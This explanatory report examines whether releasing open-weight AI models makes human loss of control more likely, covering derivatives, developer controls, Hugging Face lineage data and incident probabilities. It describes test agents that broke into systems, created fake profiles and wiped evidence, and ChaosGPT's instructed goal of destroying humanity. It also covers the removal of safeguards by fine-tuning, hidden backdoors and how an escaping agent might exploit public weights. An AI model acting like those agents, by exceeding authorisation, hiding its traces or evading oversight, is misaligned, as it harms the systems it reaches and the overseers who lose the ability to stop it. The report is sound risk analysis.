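# Does Publishing AI Model Weights Make Loss of Human Control More Likely?

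## Open weights, derivatives and what it means to lose control

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Most of the best-known chatbots are not open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to them as a service. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have published the weights of large models, which other people have copied, retrained and built products on.

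Some critics of publishing model weights argue that nobody supervises the altered copies, and that some of these copies may one day act in ways no one can stop. They want developers to keep the most capable models closed until researchers understand them well. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "control" means and who is supposed to have it. People can agree that a developer gives up control of a model by publishing it, but disagree about whether this brings humanity closer to losing control of AI.

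### What a developer publishes

A language model is a very long calculation. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps to give better predictions. Later rounds of training adjust the same weights so that the model follows instructions, or refuses to help build a bomb. The model's refusals and its knowledge of chemistry are stored in the same mass of numbers, with no separate list of rules that a reader could check. A person who has the weights and a fairly short program to run the calculation has the complete model.

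The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes seven levels of access to AI models, from closed to open. Outsiders cannot use the most closed models, such as Google's Flamingo, at all. At the next three levels, people can use a model through a single application, call it from their own software (Anthropic's Claude 4), or also fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own examples, through the developer's service (OpenAI's GPT-5). The developer does not release the weights at any of these four levels. At the fifth, anyone can download the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. A few developers also publish the training data and code with some restrictions on use, as with BLOOM, and even fewer publish all of this without restrictions.

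People often loosely call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of the term for software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the code for preparing the data, training the model and running it, along with enough detail about the data for others to build a similar model. Llama does not meet that standard, because Meta publishes only the code for running the model and attaches restrictive licence terms. The difference matters a great deal to scientists studying why a model behaves as it does, but much less for control, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and change it.

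Anyone who downloads a model's weights also needs hardware that can run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates what some large open-weight models require. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 405 gigabytes of memory at one byte per weight and 810 at the original two bytes. The one-byte version needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly $25,000 each, they cost $200,000, not counting servers or electricity. The comparable figure for DeepSeek's v3 is about $256,000. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in 2026 and the largest open-weight model as of July that year, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s. DeepSeek has also published a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights, that runs on a personal computer. Most people who want to use the largest models rent hardware from a cloud company,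 so a copy that has left its developer's control often still runs on machines the cloud company owns.

### How others make a derivative

The most common way to change a released model is fine-tuning, which means training the weights further on a smaller set of examples, usually for one task. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Solaiman and colleagues give a figure of 3.25 terabytes for Llama 3.1 405B. Low-rank adaptation needs less because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a square table of weights, *W*, with 4,096 numbers on each side holds about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation trains two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), whose product has the same shape as *W*. The altered model then uses *W* + *BA*. The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers between them, about 0.4 per cent of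 the original, and these are all anyone has to train, store or pass on. A model adapted this way can perform somewhat worse than one with every weight adjusted.

Medical note-taking is one of the ordinary uses that Bengio and colleagues mention. Suppose a clinic wants to turn recordings of consultations into notes in its house style. It downloads an open-weight model, gathers a few thousand old transcripts with the doctors' notes on them, and trains a correction of the kind just described. It then runs the modified model on a server in the building, so that no patient's words go to an outside company. The company that trained the original model doesn't know about the clinic or its version, which writes tidier notes than the original but may be worse at other tasks, such as writing poetry.

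Merging needs no training. Two derivatives of the same base model have weights that line up position by position, so a hobbyist can average them, and the result often keeps some of the skills of both. Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer digits, as in the step from 810 to 405 gigabytes above, and pruning removes some weights. In distillation, someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model is a derivative only in a loose sense, because it has its own weights and its maker may have needed only the larger model's answers.

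A model can be built into an agent without changing its weights. An agent is a model inside a program that carries out the actions the model outputs, such as running a command, opening a page or sending a message, then feeds the results back to the model and repeats. The clinic's note-writer only produces text. If the same weights ran inside an agent with a bank login and an instruction to pay the clinic's invoices, the model's mistakes would have consequences before anyone had read them. What a derivative can do therefore depends as much on the program that runs it as on its training.

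### What the developer can no longer do

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, draws the important line on the scale of openness at the point where weights become public, because developers then lose the ability to monitor use, update filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

| Lever | While the model stays closed | After publication |
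|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The developer can log requests and look for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Limit | The developer can filter requests and answers and cap how much anyone uses | Whoever runs the copy chooses the filters, or runs none |
| Patch | One update reaches every user | The developer can publish a better version, which nobody has to install |
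| Revoke access | The developer can close a customer's account | There is no account to close |
| Withdraw | The developer can turn the model off for everyone | The developer can stop offering the download; existing copies go on working |

The table slightly overstates the difference between open and closed models. A developer that publishes weights often sells the same model as a service too, and keeps all its controls over the customers who use it there. Platforms where people share models and code, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can take a model down. Bengio and colleagues think this is a real barrier to casual bad actors, though a motivated one will find a copy elsewhere. Researchers have also tried marking the weights so that a model's descendants can be traced, but making the marks survive later modification is an unsolved problem. Controls on closed models can also fail, and attackers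 were still getting past their safeguards at a high rate when the *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026.

Of the controls a developer loses by publishing a model's weights, the ability to patch the model is the easiest to overlook. Everyone who builds on an open-weight model inherits its flaws, including those discovered later. If a researcher finds that an odd string of characters makes the model ignore its instructions, the host of a closed model can fix the problem for every user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only announce a fix. Our clinic then has to hear about it, download the new version, train its correction again and check that the notes still come out right, and many clinics won't do all of that.

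Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because copies run without contacting the developer. The developer can't shut them down remotely, deleting the official download doesn't remove them from other people's disks, and nobody can count them. A company that wrongly keeps a model closed this year, by contrast, can publish it next year, though any good the model would have done in between is lost. Theft would leave the developer of a closed model equally unable to recall it, but Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025.

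Zhang lists five properties, drawn from earlier research, that set open-weight models apart. Two are losses for the developer, which cannot take back access and cannot monitor or moderate use. The other three are broader access, easier customisation, and the ability to adapt and run the model locally, which are why people want the weights. The losses and the benefits both come from users having their own copy of the model. The privacy that protects a clinic's recordings when it runs the model locally also hides a fraudster's use of it.

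### Three things people call losing control

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the copies. In this report, a "lost copy" is one that the developer does not control, whether or not someone else does. Usually someone else does. A clinic that uses a Meta model to write notes, for example, controls its copy better than Meta could.

A runaway agent is a running AI system that does things its operator, a person or company, did not authorize and may not have noticed. Its weights can be open or closed. The operator may regain control in a minute by ending the program, or may take much longer if the agent has reached other people's computers.

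The phrase "loss of control" on its own is best kept for the event people have in mind when they speak of humanity losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues define it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to "operate outside of ...", and people could regain control only at enormous cost, if at all. "Anyone" includes developers, operators, cloud companies, police and governments, so a system that any one of them could still rein in does not qualify. Nor does a system that everyone loses control of only briefly.

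According to the same account, loss of control would require three conditions. An AI system needs sufficient capabilities, such as carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading oversight and copying itself to new machines. It also needs a propensity to use them in ways that undermine control. Finally, people have to deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so, which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. An agent with full access to a cloud account, unlike a customer-service chatbot, could create new computing resources for itself.

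Experts disagree sharply about how likely all this is. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post Bengio wrote in the early months of powerful chatbots, described "profound disagreements among AI scientists" about it. According to the 2026 report, some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control. They made that judgment before the summer of 2026, when agents from several leading laboratories broke into real computer systems.

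The report covers only what it calls active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine oversight. In passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer do without it, which can happen without any system misbehaving. Thousands of ordinary derivatives like the clinic's are more obviously relevant to the passive kind than to the active kind. But closed models encourage that dependence just as readily, and the case against open weights is mostly about AI that acts on its own.

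### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

The incidents of that summer put the phrase "rogue AI" into the newspapers, which used it for very different things. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 9 October 2026) distinguishes four of them: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do this every day, at a cost Sourbut puts in the trillions of dollars a year, but Sourbut still regards the problem as largely manageable because defenders keep finding and patching weak points. Breaking out means getting out of an environment built to contain the system. Sourbut counts both as having happened already, and uses the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test as a running example. The essay, written in October, treats full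 escape and insider infiltration as still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

Breaking in and breaking out are things a runaway agent does. Full escape is closer to loss of control, though an escaped system that the authorities could find and shut down within a week would still not meet the report's definition. Insider infiltration, if it means an AI working against an organisation from a trusted position within it, could happen with a model whose weights had never been released. So the most worrying items on the list don't require open weights, and none of the four consists of a person downloading a model.

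However, publishing a model's weights changes what an escape would involve. When an agent built on a closed model breaks out of its test environment, the model normally keeps running on the developer's servers, where the developer can stop it. To escape permanently, the agent would have to copy its weights, a very large file, past controls on how much data can leave the developer's systems. An agent built on an open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle because its weights are already on a public website. Losing control of copies can therefore contribute to loss of human control, but it isn't enough by itself. The escaped system would still need hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips to run a large model, and it could keep using them only if their owner didn't notice or didn't object.

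### Three hard cases

A fraudster might fine-tune an open-weight model to write messages in the style of a particular bank, then use them to steal from pensioners. The developer no longer controls that copy, and its safeguards have failed to prevent harm. Yet the model does exactly what the fraudster wants, and it will stop when the fraudster stops or the police take away the computer. This is misuse, in which a person intends the harm and uses the model to cause it. Ordinary misuse depends on control, since a fraudster has no use for a model that doesn't follow instructions, so it is not a small instance of lost control. The remedies also differ, because arresting the fraudster ends the fraud, but no arrest would end a loss of control.

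Reports of real cases seldom include enough detail to sort them so neatly. In *Rogue AI*, the consultant Furze (2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents, and declines to call it rogue AI. Furze is right if people sent the swarm to steal those records, but if they sent it to do something else, it was a runaway. The number of stolen records is the same in both cases, so we can learn little about control by counting harms.

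An agent can misbehave and still be switched off. In August 2026, Scientific American reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed unsanctioned actions on the open internet by agents it was testing on a cybersecurity challenge. Most came from an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a couple from one running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Fortune (2026), the agents created fake profiles, attacked service providers and wiped the evidence. These were runaway agents in the plainest sense, but they were running in a test, on closed models whose developers could cut them off, so this was not loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed this incident and two others at Level 2 on the institute's own scale of loss-of-control risk. A graded scale is sensible because it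 lets researchers treat a runaway agent as possible evidence about something worse without claiming that the worse outcome has occurred.

There is an objection even to calling such agents runaways. A commentator quoted in Fortune said the agents in the Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is a fair complaint about the word "rogue", which suggests a will of its own, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that no one had specifically authorised the actions. These statements can both be true, because people can set a goal without approving the steps an agent takes to reach it. An operator who learns of those steps only afterwards was not in control of the agent, even if the goal was legitimate.

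An off switch also depends on someone noticing that it is needed. The AI Security Institute learned what its agents had been doing "on investigation". Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do, and that people cannot contain what they cannot see. With a closed model, at least the operator and the developer are in a position to notice a runaway agent and stop it, whereas with a derivative on a private machine there may be only the operator. Losing control of a copy of the weights can therefore make a runaway agent harder to detect and stop.

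The remaining case is a person who wants the agent to be unstoppable. In April 2023 an anonymous programmer took Auto-GPT, a freely available program that turned OpenAI's language models into agents, gave it a list of goals that included destroying humanity, and set it to run continuously without asking for approval at each step. The agent, called ChaosGPT, searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and posted about it on Twitter, but made no progress toward destroying humanity. It posed no serious threat, though language models have become much more capable since then.

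The case is still useful for testing the definitions because it shows that misuse and loss of control can overlap. Its maker intended harm, or pretended to, which makes it misuse. If the system had been able to do what its maker asked, the result would also have been a deliberate loss of control. Bengio and colleagues allow that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control out of malice, because they believe humans should have less control, or because attachment to AI systems has led them to think restrictions on those systems are wrong. It is very uncertain how common such people are and whether they could make a future system do this. So what someone intended at the start doesn't determine whether anyone is in control later. A better test is to ask who could stop the system now if they chose to, and what they would have to give up to do so.

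ChaosGPT is also an awkward example to cite against open weights, because the agent program was open but the model was closed. OpenAI could have ended the episode by cancelling an account. Someone who repeated the stunt today with a downloaded model on their own hardware would have a far more capable model, and its developer could not cut off their access, though the machine could still be switched off.

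### From a lost copy to loss of control

A copy of a model is lost when its developer cannot control it, whereas loss of control means that no party can control the model and that getting control back would be ruinously hard. Arguments against open weights sometimes treat the two as the same and conclude that publication is dangerous by definition. But everyone who runs a copy of a published model controls that copy, though some of these people will be careless or malicious. Developers have been publishing capable language models for years, and society has not lost control of AI even though every one of those copies is lost. A closed model could also, in principle, slip from everyone's control while its weights remained on its developer's own servers.

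That leaves a question about cause and probability. Write *L* for loss of control. What matters about publishing a given model is the difference

P(*L* | the developer publishes the weights) − P(*L* | the developer keeps them),

which is the marginal risk of the release. Nobody can put numbers to either term. The difference could be small and still matter, because small additions from many releases can accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues point out. It could also be negative for some models, if the outsiders who study published weights find flaws that the developer would have missed and other developers learn from them.

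Publishing a model can affect each of the report's three conditions. It does not by itself make the model more capable, though other people may then improve it. It lets anyone change the model's propensities by training, for better or worse. It also increases the number of settings in which the model runs, and each operator decides what the model may access and do. For a copy outside the developer's control to lead to loss of human control, some derivative would have to act against human control, whether by accident or by someone's design. The person running it and everyone else with access to the hardware would have to be unable or unwilling to stop it. It would then have to keep running while a great many people tried to turn it off.

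## The argument that derivatives escape oversight

The person running a copy of a published model can usually switch it off, so any one copy is an unlikely route to loss of control. Critics of open weights worry about the number of copies. Thousands of people can change a published model and run it however they like, and it might take only one of them to produce a system that nobody can stop. Few writers set out every step of this argument. In full, it has six premises:

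1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, limit, patch, revoke or withdraw the copies.
2. Other people make many derivatives, which differ from the model the developer tested.
3. Some derivatives lack the original's safeguards, or acquire aims that its developer did not intend.
4. Some operators take no precautions against losing control of the derivatives they run.
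5. Some derivatives are capable enough to keep running when people try to stop them.
6. If the developer had kept the model closed, this would not have happened.

The conclusion is that publishing a capable model's weights makes loss of control more likely.

The first premise is true more or less by definition, because publishing weights means handing out copies that run without the developer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that the April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

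Premise 2 is partly true by definition, since a derivative differs from its base model, but the number of derivatives and how much they differ are empirical questions. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are entirely empirical. The weak versions of 3 and 4 are easy to accept because a single case makes each of them true, and Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Premise 5 is much more doubtful. Premise 6 is also empirical, but it is harder to check than the others because it concerns what would have happened if the developer had decided differently.

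Even if all six premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Premises 3, 4 and 5 are each about "some" derivatives or operators, and these could be different ones. A hobbyist might strip the safeguards from a small model that can't do much, while a bank runs a very capable derivative under close supervision. The dangerous case is a capable derivative with no safeguards and a careless operator. This combination can arise without anyone planning it, because many people in several countries often handle an open-weight model before somebody uses it. Casper and colleagues point out that one of them can introduce harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, which stays hidden until a particular input triggers it. The eventual operator may not know that safeguards are missing or that harmful behaviour has been added.

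### Operators who take no precautions

The fullest case for worrying about careless operators is Andrew Dickson's *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), a post on LessWrong, an online forum that has long hosted discussion of AI risk. Dickson observes that nearly all research on keeping powerful AI under control assumes an operator who wants to keep control and will make some effort to do so. A race between companies or countries might tempt operators to cut corners, but Dickson expects even racing laboratories to keep some precautions, since they have the money and the motive. People who build on open models outside the laboratories may take no precautions.

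In the post, Dickson argues against researchers who saw loss of control as mainly a problem inside laboratories. Dickson concludes that the danger from open models is at least as severe as that from systems inside the laboratories, that it is far harder to reduce, and that nobody has a workable plan for reducing it. Dickson also concludes that the danger is growing quickly as open models approach the abilities of closed ones and developers turn them into agents. Still, Dickson calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open-source AI today.

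The sequel, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* (2026), replies to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's essay is nearly 20,000 words long and covers AI's dangers and the defences against them, but by Dickson's account it never mentions open models. Dickson tests the proposed defences on open models and finds that most fail. Anyone can download an open model anonymously, undo the training that makes it behave well and turn off the filters around it. Dickson concludes that even if Anthropic learned to control its own systems perfectly, this would do nothing about an open model run by somebody else.

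That is true of monitoring and access rules, which work only on a company's own servers, but less true of research. If a laboratory publishes a good method for supervising agents, the clinic that runs the note-writer can use it too. But the method helps only operators who want to use it, and Dickson's argument is about operators who don't.

Dickson predicts that every possible use of AI agents, however destructive, "will be attempted at least once, by someone, somewhere in the world", and cites ChaosGPT, an agent whose maker told it to destroy humanity. ChaosGPT is good evidence that people will try such things, but not that they will succeed.

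*Silent Brothers* (2026) provides broader evidence of ordinary carelessness. It covers Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on one's own hardware. By default, only the machine itself can reach the model, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days, the security researchers SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys found 175,108 machines exposed this way in 130 countries. On nearly half, the model was set up to use tools, for example to run code or operate other software. At least 201 machines used a standard instruction telling the model to drop its safeguards. Many of the machines that stayed online didn't require a password.

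None of this amounts to a runaway agent. SentinelLABS was mainly concerned that criminals would use the machines to send spam or get at their owners' files. But an operator who lets strangers give orders to a model that can run code has probably not thought much about what the model might do on its own. The researchers could not classify the networks behind 16 to 19 per cent of the machines, so outsiders may not know whom to contact when something goes wrong on one of them.

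### What a test of the base model tells us

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before they release it. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that the results do not transfer to the model's derivatives. After the weights are published, other people fine-tune the model, merge it with other models, compress it or build it into an agent, and still others modify those versions. Nobody has to repeat the tests on a derivative before using it, and the developer does not learn what others have done with the model. The gap between what the developer tested and what people are running therefore widens with each generation. As evidence, Toh and Jain cite experiments in which researchers removed a model's safety training for a few hundred dollars or less.

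The claim is clearly correct in a weak form, since a derivative may fail a test that the original model passed. Toh and Jain make the stronger claim that an evaluation of the base model "says little about its derivatives". Most of the experiments they cite involve deliberate attempts to break the safeguards. One also found some weakening after fine-tuning on harmless data, but that doesn't show how far a typical derivative strays from the original. A test of the original is probably a fair guide to a copy whose weights have only been rounded, but a poor guide to one retrained to obey every request.

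Repeating the developer's tests on a derivative would not always reveal how it differs from the original model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models.

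A developer can do better by fine-tuning its own model before release to be as dangerous as its staff can make it. If the result still isn't very dangerous, they have learned something about the whole family of derivatives. Casper and colleagues list this kind of testing among the unsolved technical problems of open weights. One difficulty is that the results go out of date. A commenter on Dickson's first post gave the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone could use a public set of about 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning to cheaply turn Llama into a reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. Meta's testers could not have tried this because the method did not yet exist.

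Closed models have untested derivatives too. Researchers have removed GPT-4's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. Toh and Jain answer that the company running the service can detect this and cut the customer off. With open weights, nobody can recall the derivative once someone finds the problem.

### How small chances add up

Simple arithmetic shows why the number of operators worries people. Suppose *N* operators each run a derivative, and each has a chance *p* per year of an uncontained incident, meaning a runaway agent that its operator cannot promptly stop.

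 If the incidents are independent of one another, the chance that a single operator gets through the year without one is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance of at least one incident is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If *p*, the chance that a given operator causes an incident in a year, is 1 in 10,000, then the chance of at least one incident in a year is about 1 per cent with 100 operators. With 10,000 operators it is about 63 per cent, even though each operator is no more dangerous. The chance also grows over time, reaching nearly 10 per cent over ten years with 100 operators.

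The formula is sound, but nobody has measured *p*. If it is 1 in a million, 10,000 operators have only a 1 per cent chance of an incident between them. Even if 10,000 operators went a year without an incident, that would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only values of *p* above about 3 in 10,000. And since *p* presumably rises as models become more capable, a good record with last year's models is weak evidence about next year's.

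*N* is uncertain too, as the Ollama survey shows. Of the 175,108 machines, more than a third appeared in the scans only once. SentinelLABS counted a persistent core of 23,000, and about 5,000 that were both well equipped and online most of the time. The choice between these figures makes a great difference:

| Yearly chance per operator (*p*) | 100 operators | 5,000 | 23,000 | 175,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
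| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 39% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 2% | 16% |

Even 5,000 is probably too high. The machines in the survey mostly ran small models, most often with 8 to 14 billion weights, and a model that size is unlikely to evade everyone's control. The largest models need far more hardware. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk of deliberate misuse of those models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. The same limit applies to accidents. *N* should count only capable deployments, meaning strong models that are running with the tools and permissions to do damage. An unused derivative on a website adds nothing to *N*, however many times people have copied it, but one operator with a rented data centre could add hundreds.

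### Shared flaws and careless operators

The formula also assumes that incidents are independent, but derivatives of one base model have much in common. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a widely used base can cause failures in many applications at once. The Ollama machines belonged to thousands of unconnected people, yet Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every measure, and 48 per cent of the machines had models compressed in the same format.

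Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a base model has a serious hidden flaw. If it does, each of its 10,000 operators has a 1 in 100 chance of an incident that year, and if it doesn't, they have none. Each operator's overall chance is still 1 in 10,000, and the expected number of incidents is still one. But the chance of at least one incident is about 1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the risks were independent, because 99 times out of 100 there is no flaw. If there is a flaw, about 100 incidents happen in the same year. Correlation therefore makes a quiet year more likely and a bad year much worse, which makes early, isolated accidents a less reliable warning.

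Operators also don't all have the same *p*. Suppose 9,900 of the 10,000 are careful and each have a 1 in a million chance of an incident, while the other 100 are careless and each have a 1 in 100 chance. The chance of at least one incident is then about 64 per cent. Making the careful operators perfect would reduce it only to 63 per cent, whereas making the careless ones as careful as the rest would reduce it to 1 per cent.

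This is why the argument concerns the least careful operator rather than the typical one. Dickson's argument can hold even if most people who use open models are responsible and the average derivative is harmless, because a small minority could still account for nearly all the risk. The developer of a closed model can impose some precautions on careless customers or cut off their access. With an open model, the only precautions are those the operator chooses or someone else, such as a cloud company, enforces.

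### An incident need not be a catastrophe

Everything so far has been about the chance of an incident, which could be quite minor. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible events by their severity and by how hard they are to stop. The mildest, called deviations, do some harm but fall short of what the US government would treat as a national-level event. An agent that runs up a large cloud bill before its operator notices would be a deviation. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. *Loss of control* as this report uses the term begins somewhere in the bounded category.

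Estimating the chance of loss of control requires another term, *c*, the chance that an uncontained incident grows into loss of control. The yearly chance of loss of control is then 1 − (1 − *pc*)ᴺ. If *c* is 1 in 1,000, the 63 per cent for 10,000 operators falls to 0.1 per cent. That would still be alarming for an event this serious, but *c* is as much of a guess as *p*.

Much of the disagreement between Dickson and other people who worry about AI is about *c*. The second post in the series, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …* (2025), criticizes forecasts of AI's next few years for ignoring open models. In the comments, Dickson debated Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which leading laboratories lose, or nearly lose, control of their systems. Dickson argued that if the laboratories are right to fear this, then a year later, when open models have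 caught up, loss of control of those models is "essentially guaranteed". Kokotajlo replied tentatively that by then companies and governments would have far stronger AI systems that could find and stop any threat from open models.

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, takes a similar view. Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead and thinks that, if they are well aligned, this is long enough for them to warn people and help prepare a defence, but says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. Dickson replies to Kokotajlo in the 2026 sequel that the protective systems may not exist when the danger arrives, and that using them to watch every user of open models would require surveillance on a scale few people would accept. An incident is less likely to spread if defenders have better AI than the runaway agent, but it is hard to predict whether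 they will.

### Whether keeping one model closed would help

Premise 6 gets the least attention and may be the hardest to defend. Dickson argues that a single powerful open model exposes the world to roughly the same risk as if every model of that class were open. If so, a developer that keeps its model closed prevents very little when a rival publishes an equally good one. The premise is much more plausible if every developer at that level withholds its weights and keeps them from leaking. Meta's early Llama weights leaked online within a week of the company sharing them with selected researchers in 2023.

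Tse and colleagues say there is "no substantial evidence" that open release makes loss of control a greater risk than closed release does, so their framework leaves it out of the list of risks that open release makes worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears, though Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open models and has an interest in the answer. Their reading of the track record is fair, but that record covers only models that could not have escaped human control in any case. Dickson's argument is about more capable models, which have no track record yet.

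Toh and Jain, who want the strongest models kept closed, accept that some weights will leak and that some developers will publish regardless. They claim only that restriction would make uncontrolled copies of those models rarer and harder to obtain, which would reduce *N*, the number of capable deployments in the formula. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, halving *N* from 10,000 to 5,000 would lower the yearly chance of an incident from 63 to 39 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent would require cutting *N* to about 100.

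## How many derivatives exist and what they are used for

Nobody keeps a register of derivatives. The closest substitute is Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish their weights and other people upload their own versions. Each upload gets a page called a repository, which holds the weights and a description. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories there on 28 February 2026.

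That figure is much larger than the number of derivatives people care about. Some repositories hold base models, some hold several compressed versions of one model, and some hold no model. Wu and colleagues excluded the newest repositories and those probably too small to hold a useful model, which left 967,002. Only 7 per cent of these had two or more "likes" from the site's users. Likes are a poor measure of use, but most uploads evidently get very little attention.

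### Rebuilding the family trees

People who upload a derivative can tag it with the name of the model they started from and the kind of change they made. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these tags for the 1.86 million models then on the site and linked each declared parent to its child. The links lead back from a derivative to the base model at the top of its family tree.

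The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 language model, for example, had 146 derivatives. Eighteen came directly from the base model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantisation. All the other declared derivatives descended from two of the fine-tuned models. Many trees have this wide, shallow shape, although a few models were nearly 40 generations below their base.

Long chains are uncommon, however. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a parent and a model fine-tuned from it, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Each child in these trees has one parent, so about 21 per cent of the fine-tuned models had a grandparent in the tree and about 6 per cent had a great-grandparent. The roughly four-fifths without a grandparent were one declared round of fine-tuning from the model at the top of their tree. Toh and Jain's worry about a gap that widens with each generation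 therefore applies to a minority of the derivatives on public record.

It is harder to tell how much a child differs from its parent, because Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions and did not test their behaviour. In 23 per cent of parent-child pairs, the two models had different declared tasks, such as generating text and classifying it. This probably understates how many derivatives are specialised, because the categories are broad. The clinic's note-writer would count as "text generation", like the chatbot it came from. The number of fine-tuned models, 191,072, is a better guide, but people also fine-tune models for general use.

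Licences and documentation change in a more worrying way. In about 15 per cent of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the derivative had a different licence from its parent, and most of these changes were from restrictive terms to permissive ones. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass on its terms. When people changed the licence on a Gemma derivative, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Some of these changes may breach the original licence. Laufer and colleagues suggest that a preference for openness outweighs the fear of being sued.

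Each model can also have a "model card", a document describing its purpose, performance and limitations. A parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards with wording typical of automatically generated text. If a developer describes a weakness in a base model on its card, somebody who comes across only a grandchild of that model may never see the warning.

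### Who makes them, and which ones people download

For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The 200-download cutoff removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site but only 2.4 per cent of the downloads.

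Company-made models accounted for about 70 per cent of downloads before 2022, but 37 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share for models made by individuals with no declared affiliation rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Longpre and colleagues kept no information that would identify users, so we can learn much less from their study about who downloads the models.

Many of the popular uploaders are intermediaries that compress a large company's model or convert it to another format so that it runs on ordinary computers. These versions should behave much like the original. Three such groups accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old.

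The share of derivatives that are only compressed copies depends on whether one counts models or downloads. Thirteen of Granite's eighteen direct derivatives were compressed copies. But when Longpre and colleagues had annotators classify 2,875 of the most downloaded models, compressed copies accounted for only 4 per cent of downloads, compared with 21 per cent for fine-tuned derivatives and 16 per cent for models given further general training. Compression has since become more common, with models that used quantisation rising from 4 per cent of downloads in 2024 to 12 per cent in 2025.

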